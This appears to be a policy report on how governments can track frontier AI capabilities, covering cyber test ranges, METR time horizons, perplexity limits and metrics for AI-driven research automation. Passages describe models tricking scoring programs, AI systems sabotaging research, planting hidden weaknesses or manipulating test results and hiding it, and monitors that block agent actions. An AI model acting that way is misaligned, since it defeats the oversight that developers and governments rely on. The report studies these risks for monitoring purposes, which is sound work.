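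AISI responded to saturation by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. These were the results for three OpenAI models:

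| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

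The share of successful runs went from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so that number alone would have given no warning of the change. It also did not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, even though time and cost both fell by more than 60% between them. Cost also matters because it affects how many attackers can afford to try. A government that spends months building a range should therefore record partial progress for models that fail, and time and cost for models that succeed.

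### When the test takes place

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and AISI published its results on December 1. A test this close to launch can inform decisions about launch safeguards, but it leaves other organizations almost no time to improve their defenses.

For dangers inside the company, a test just before release comes even later, because employees may already have used the model for weeks. An accident can also happen during the testing itself. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review process before internal deployment, which is a better time for a first full test.

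A drawback of testing earlier is that an unfinished model may do badly simply because it has not had its later training. Results can also change a lot between two versions of the same model, as they did with Mythos Preview. One sensible arrangement would be to run quick automated tests during training, a full evaluation before employees can use the model widely, and a repeat evaluation on the exact version that customers will get. This would require more staff and computing power, and Axios reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are already straining evaluators.

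### Whether tests can foresee sudden jumps

Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, and lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The same problem applies to biology. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

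All-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress look like a jump, has an especially large effect on long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the model has the same independent chance p of completing each one. The chance of completing the whole attack is p^32:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step by nine percentage points turns an attack that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. The formula is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can get stuck on a single one. But results from The Last Ones show a similar pattern. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22, while complete takeovers rose from zero to three in ten attempts. An official tracking completed steps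 would have seen that models were already getting halfway through the attack when there were still no takeovers.

This method works only for attacks that evaluators have thought of and divided into steps. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, and still look weaker on existing benchmarks. It recommends that experts then work out which obstacles to an attack the ability might remove. They can begin only after someone notices the ability, so the first warning may come from a developer's employees or from users, before any test for it exists.

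## Trends in general capability

Measures of general capability combine results from many ordinary tasks to track how fast models are improving overall. A sharp rise gives officials a reason to look for new dangers before anyone knows what they are.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced the measure in March 2025.

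### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170, including these:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format | 56 minutes |
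| Make a trading simulator run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

Next, METR times professionals with about five years' experience as they attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no usable times, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.

The model then attempts each task several times, using software tools, and a program scores the results. Staff check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks for each model.

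Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

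The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

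The human times also come from people who are new to the task. When METR gave contractors problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. A "two-hour task" may therefore take an employee who knows the system 7 to 24 minutes.

### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling time is D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. METR's later estimates imply much faster growth:

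| METR estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Part of this acceleration comes from a change in method. In January 2026 METR expanded its set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer. The change shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It also lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. An official who compared the January figure with the previous year's would have mistaken some of the effect of the new tasks for faster progress.

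Some of the acceleration seems real, because the old tasks alone also gave a shorter doubling time for recent models (109 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019). But estimates for short periods are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR calculated a much shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

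The November figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, an account of METR's latest update. At that rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about threefold in six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2), whereas at the original rate it would not quite have doubled. A government that takes six months to respond to a measurement would therefore be responding to models with about a third of the horizon of those available by then.

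The November estimate shows no sign yet of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

### Longer tasks and judgment

By spring 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no more models until November. Officials who relied on the chart therefore had no measurement of frontier models during a period in which, at the current rate, the time horizon would have roughly tripled.

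*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on November 20, adds tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original set. According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The update also included more open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose tasks like these because they bear on whether AI can take over AI research. It had also studied that question inside one company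 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. Choosing a good research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, so there is little to train on. Two tasks provide little evidence of a general weakness in judgment, and designing an evaluation that satisfies METR's own researchers is a demanding test. But the pattern is relevant to dangerous capabilities, because a computer can check whether a model has broken into a network, while a long weapons project involves many decisions that nobody can grade quickly.

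### The trend as a forecast

A trend gives early warning only if it predicts later readings. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used the time horizon to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

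Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The new estimate was weak evidence by itself because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes the 6.4 hours or so expected from the old seven-month trend, given that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra had better evidence from individual tasks. Of 19 that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra also pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would have taken one person weeks or months.

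Assuming a 40-hour working week, the November result falls at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March guess. The comparison is rough because the year is not over and METR has changed its tasks. The comparison suggests that Cotra was right to expect more than the old trend implied but then overcorrected.

In the original paper, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to project that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about seven months, in mid-2027. The paper was right that horizons would keep growing, but in under two years the expected date moved to more than a year before the start of its range and more than three years before the end. Officials who had planned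 around 2029 would have lost much of their preparation time.

### How far the numbers can shift

A time horizon near the top of METR's range depends on a small number of tasks. In a March 2026 research note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon using only unpublished tasks, and it fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few optimization problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

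In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6, which had occasionally failed very short tasks, succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell to nine hours, even though a model with those results would be strictly better. This happened because a single curve has to fit both short and long tasks. Failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

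The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. In the January task set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more.

#### A reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models

METR assumes in its formula that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data instead. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, their version predicted success better than METR's on all 12 of their measures.

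They found that tasks of about 30 minutes are only slightly harder for a model than tasks of about two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the different methods nearly agree.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between a task's difficulty for models and the time it takes humans could turn flat or steep again for tasks longer than those METR had. If tasks of 40 to 200 hours were all about equally hard for a model, a modest improvement could raise the horizon from 40 hours to 200, and officials would see an alarming acceleration that meant little. A plot of difficulty against human time revealed the first flat region and would reveal another, so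 METR or a government should publish one with every new set of tasks.

#### A check on the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

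The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error does change the date at which models reach a particular horizon. A factor of 2.3 shifts that date by 1.2 doublings, or a bit over four months at the current rate. So officials can be reasonably confident in the pace of growth, but they should allow about four months either way on any date they read off the chart, in addition to other sources of error.

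If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured trend would understate the real growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

### A narrow range of tasks

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

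In some fields, the time a person needs for a task may not predict at all how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study of video understanding, in which human time had little to do with whether a model succeeded. Another group found the same weak link across a wide range of job tasks. A time horizon in hours would be nearly meaningless in those fields, even if the models were improving quickly.

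*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on their employees' real work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the most advanced models in September 2026, Naam gives a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

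Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures. But even after dividing the METR-style horizons by ten, they would still be more than three times OpenAI's figure. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If that continues, the METR-style time horizon will increasingly overstate what models can do in ordinary work.

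### Whether capability has a scale

The main alternative to time horizons is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the available scores together. The index can compare models that never took the same test, and it continues to work when individual benchmarks become too easy. Its units have no outside meaning, however. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later 150, simply because it had changed the scale.

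The index rises in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon rises exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither trend is the true picture, because "there is no good y-axis for AI capability". A measurement can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

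Lewis applies this to METR's time horizons for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen much more steadily, and each additional six percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

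Lewis's explanation is that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child may take minutes to do a multiplication that an adult does in a second, and an adult may need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an afternoon. If so, steady progress in AI would produce an exponential curve because of how human completion times grow, whatever was happening inside the models.

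The apparent acceleration in 2024 may also be partly a measurement artifact. Around then, the best models moved from METR's one-step tasks to its longer ones. When a task has many steps, as a 32-step cyberattack does, a small improvement at each step has a large effect on the result. Epoch AI's index sped up at about the same time, but new reasoning benchmarks were also appearing then, which separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks do. Both measures may therefore overstate the acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

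The argument is persuasive against claims such as "AI is ten times as capable as a year ago". It matters less for monitoring, because officials mostly need to know which models are stronger and when they first manage a certain kind of work. Whatever scale is used, a model that completes a week of programming can do something that last year's models could not. Officials should be more careful about claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down, since those depend entirely on the scale.

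### Perplexity as a yardstick

To measure a model's perplexity, or how well it predicts text, an evaluator takes a passage, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and calculates

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

A lower perplexity is better. If a model gave the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been guessing at random among four tokens each time.

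On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure was perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

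Developers can measure perplexity during training, without human timings or a grader to decide what counts as success. A limit on perplexity could therefore take effect before a dangerous model was finished, which would be difficult with a limit on time horizons.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

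Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, the reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at mathematics did not train it to predict ordinary text. Tools and longer reasoning also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could train its model to predict ordinary text slightly worse while leaving its other skills intact. The choice of tokens also affects the result. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, so that the values of −ln p add up to 50 for each. If one model divides the passage into 25 tokens, its perplexity is e^2, or 7.4. If the other divides it into 20 longer tokens, its perplexity is e^2.5, or 12.2. Measuring the error per character would remove the effect of token choice, but it would not stop a company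 from deliberately making its model's predictions worse.

The last objection is that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This follows from the other two, because the gains from reinforcement learning are hardly reflected in perplexity, so a company at the limit could keep improving its model that way. The limit would then shift AI development away from the kind of training whose progress perplexity measures well.

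Perplexity also has no natural point at which a model matches a person, since people do not read by assigning probabilities to tokens. To set each limit, the companies would have to examine what models with that perplexity could do, so they would still need the capability tests that perplexity was supposed to replace. Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only basis for a limit. It could still be useful for developers to report in confidence during training, because an unexpected drop would justify an early test.

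### From a trend to a specific danger

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single general dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores across 39 benchmarks. A general trend is therefore a fair guide to how quickly models will improve on another test. How much it indicates about a danger depends on how closely the tasks involved resemble those in the tests.

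Progress in hacking closely resembles progress in general capability. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 131 days, or 4.3 months. This was close to the 4.7 months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks in February, though neither trend would have predicted the size of the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. The connection is much weaker in biology, where models that scored high on written tests did not clearly help novices in a real laboratory.

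Even when a dangerous capability follows the general trend, its arrival date is uncertain. Suppose experts believe a certain cyberattack requires a horizon of between one working week and one working month. Models have already reached the lower figure and would reach the higher one in about seven months. If METR's horizons are too high by a factor of 2.3, models would take four months longer. The ability could therefore exist already or be almost a year away. That range is too wide to justify delaying a particular release, but it is a good reason to start building the test for that attack now.

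Officials can also use the trend to decide how often to repeat such tests. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles more than three times between annual evaluations. A government could instead repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities each time the horizon doubles. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends tracking specific milestones instead of reducing them to one number. For hacking, a milestone might be the first time a model takes over a network that a security team is actively defending. The general trend can help officials decide when to start testing for this, but only the test can show that a model has done it.

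## How much AI research is done by AI

Capability trends predict future capabilities well only while progress keeps roughly the same pace. AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to develop AI systems, could change that pace. This work includes choosing ideas, writing code for experiments, running the experiments and interpreting the results. If AI speeds up all of it, models will improve sooner at hacking, at biology and at skills nobody has thought to test. Tracking automation can therefore warn of a wider range of dangers than a test for any one of them.

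Faster progress would also shorten the lead time of every other indicator, while ministries would need as long as before to respond.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because AI agents can produce more code and experiments than people have time to review. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records and other AI tools can help check them.

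### Faster researchers and scarce chips

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which an AI model's capability depends on its training compute and on how well its developer's algorithms use that compute. If each normally accounts for half of progress and AI improves only the algorithms, they have to advance three times as fast for overall progress to double, which is the top of Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

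Progress in algorithms in turn depends on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labor. Under these assumptions,

overall pace = ½ + ½ × √(researchers' speed-up).

If researchers worked twice as fast, the overall pace would rise only 1.2-fold. Doubling the pace would require researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra raises that estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

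Compute could be a tighter limit than this. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu, who argue that compute and thinking are complements in frontier experiments, so more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other. If a company's chips are already busy, faster researchers might mostly produce a longer queue of experiments. Better judgment about which experiments to run would help, but models have so far done badly at that kind of open-ended work. A government therefore needs to measure the pace of progress as well as the amount of automation, since a high level of automation doesn't prove that progress has accelerated.

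### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which they divide into experiments, surveys, records of daily operations and facts about the organization. They recommend four of the metrics for confidential reporting to governments. The other ten are mainly for companies and outside researchers.

| Group | Metric | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks | Whether models could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research |
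| | Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| | Staged sabotage by an AI | How much sabotage the company's monitoring catches | It does not show how often AI would try this unprompted |
| | Misalignment tests | Tendencies to cheat, deceive or sabotage | Models may recognize the test |
| | Compute efficiency | How fast the compute needed for a given score falls | Efficiency also improves for other reasons |
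| Surveys | Staff views on AI | Time saved, by type of task | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Operations | Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing AI | Priorities may have changed |
| | Defects in AI output | Errors that reviewers catch or miss | Reviewers may be worse at spotting AI's errors |
| Organization | Headcount and performance | Fewer researchers, or wider gaps between them | Companies may keep hiring until the last human task is automated |
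| | AI permissions | What agents may do without approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

Staff surveys are the easiest of these to run and among the least reliable. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Controlled trials are better evidence but have given mixed results. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. A later trial suggested the opposite, but problems with its method limit confidence in the result, according to *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton's summary of an interview with Cotra.

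Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, because they measure automation that has already happened. These metrics can still give early warning of dangerous capabilities, since heavy automation of research would come before many of the capabilities it helps to produce.

### Four metrics for governments

The metric that bears most directly on human control is AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. Each time researchers made such a decision, they would fill in a short survey on whether an AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, flagged risks or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also report how crucial the AI was and who checked its work. An increase in this metric would mean that an AI's mistakes could do more damage. The answers are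 subjective, however, and researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. A team that accepts an AI's plan after a week of checking and one that accepts it without reading it could both tick "adopted without significant modification", so officials should give most weight to the question about who checked the AI's work.

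AI subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system tried to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a hidden weakness into code or manipulating test results. The company would record what the system did, how staff found out, how severe the incident was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Even failed attempts are informative, since a rising number can mean the company needs more oversight. But the count can also rise because monitoring improves or agents do more work, and it could easily be too low, because a system that subverts research may also hide it. Officials should therefore ask for the number of incidents per million agent actions, and for the share of staged sabotage attempts that the same monitoring catches.

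Distribution of compute use is how a company divides its computing among training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and internal inference (running models for its own staff and agents). If internal inference grows relative to serving customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Companies already track this distribution closely because chips are expensive and large runs need months of planning. Officials can misread the shares if they don't also see the totals. Suppose a company uses 20 units of compute for internal inference, 40 for customers and 40 for everything else. If it loses half its customer demand and leaves those chips idle, internal inference rises from 20% to 25% of the compute in use, even though the agents are doing no more work.

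The capital share of research spending is

compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100.

The capital share should rise as a company spends more on machines relative to people. Accountants can calculate it from existing records, and it reveals less than a detailed breakdown of compute, but it is the most ambiguous of the four indicators. A company that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share becomes 82%. One very large training run would have a similar effect.

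All four could also miss the most important change. If AI does 90% of a research project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project goes ten times faster. If AI's share then rises to 99%, the project goes a hundred times faster than it originally did. Chan and colleagues point out that this last step would look small in most records of automation. Governments should also ask companies which tasks still hold up research because only people can do them.

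Companies would collect nearly all of this data, and a company that feared intervention could understate how much of its AI research is automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent third parties corroborate the results or collect the data.

### What Anthropic measured

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI does, how it oversees its agents and how it allocates its compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on developers to coordinate a slowdown days earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the public needs this information to consider a slowdown, and that the figures would probably change if developers agreed on one.

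Anthropic measured AI's share of research using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, it can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's model-development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organized them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind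 of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings.

The direction of change is convincing, but the exact figures are less reliable because Anthropic's own models did the rating. Claude might overrate AI's contribution, perhaps because agents leave fuller written records than people who think something through in a conversation. If this bias is constant, it would distort the level more than the trend. A new version of the evaluator could also change the trend, so Anthropic should rerate an old sample of tasks with each new version and ask people to rate some of them.

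The cutoff also exaggerates how abruptly the work changed. Tasks that AI almost led in February count as zero, then count in full once AI leads them. Governments should ask for the share of work at every level of the scale, since a growing share just below "AI leads" would give them earlier notice.

Developers often advertise how much of their code AI writes. At Anthropic, the share is over 90%, according to The Decoder. Cotra prefers to ask what fraction of changes to a company's code were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. That is a better indicator of human oversight, because a person who reviews every change can still stop a bad one.

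#### Oversight of agents

Anthropic's real-time monitor checks what agents are about to do and can block it. In August it handled more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. That is at least 20,000 blocked actions. A different system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Human reviewers see about 50 of those.

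A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Staged sabotage would help distinguish the two. If the monitor caught only half of the harmful actions that testers planted, and real ones were equally hard to spot, the true number of harmful actions would be about twice the number blocked. The figure of 50 transcripts is also useful because it shows how little of the agents' work people see. If agents did ten times as much work and reviewers still read 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would see a much smaller share of the work, even if the blocking rate stayed the same.

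#### Division of compute

Anthropic also published how it divided its compute between AI development and safety research from July 13 to 20. It cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not directly represent the company's effort on it. A single week is also hard to compare with others, because a large training run that starts or ends that week can change every share. The measurement will be more useful if Anthropic repeats it over longer periods. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

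### METR's assessment

A more direct approach is to measure whether progress has sped up and then look for the cause. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

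METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
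| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The comparison also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that growth in the best scores on its own index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, just after METR's baseline begins, so METR is measuring a further acceleration from an already fast period. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, so a different scale could give a different multiple.

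METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, its pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times what it was before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but considered other factors likely to have been important in late 2025. Globaia attributes the speed-up mainly to AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

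*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The simple model above is a reason for caution about that extrapolation, because going from double to quadruple the old pace would require researchers' speed-up to rise from 9-fold to 49-fold. But AI has already helped produce a large speed-up within months, so a government cannot safely assume that diminishing returns will keep the pace steady.

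#### The redactions

The public can't check most of this. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since a description of exactly how AI speeds up research would show others how to do it. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have disagreed with METR's reading if they had seen it.

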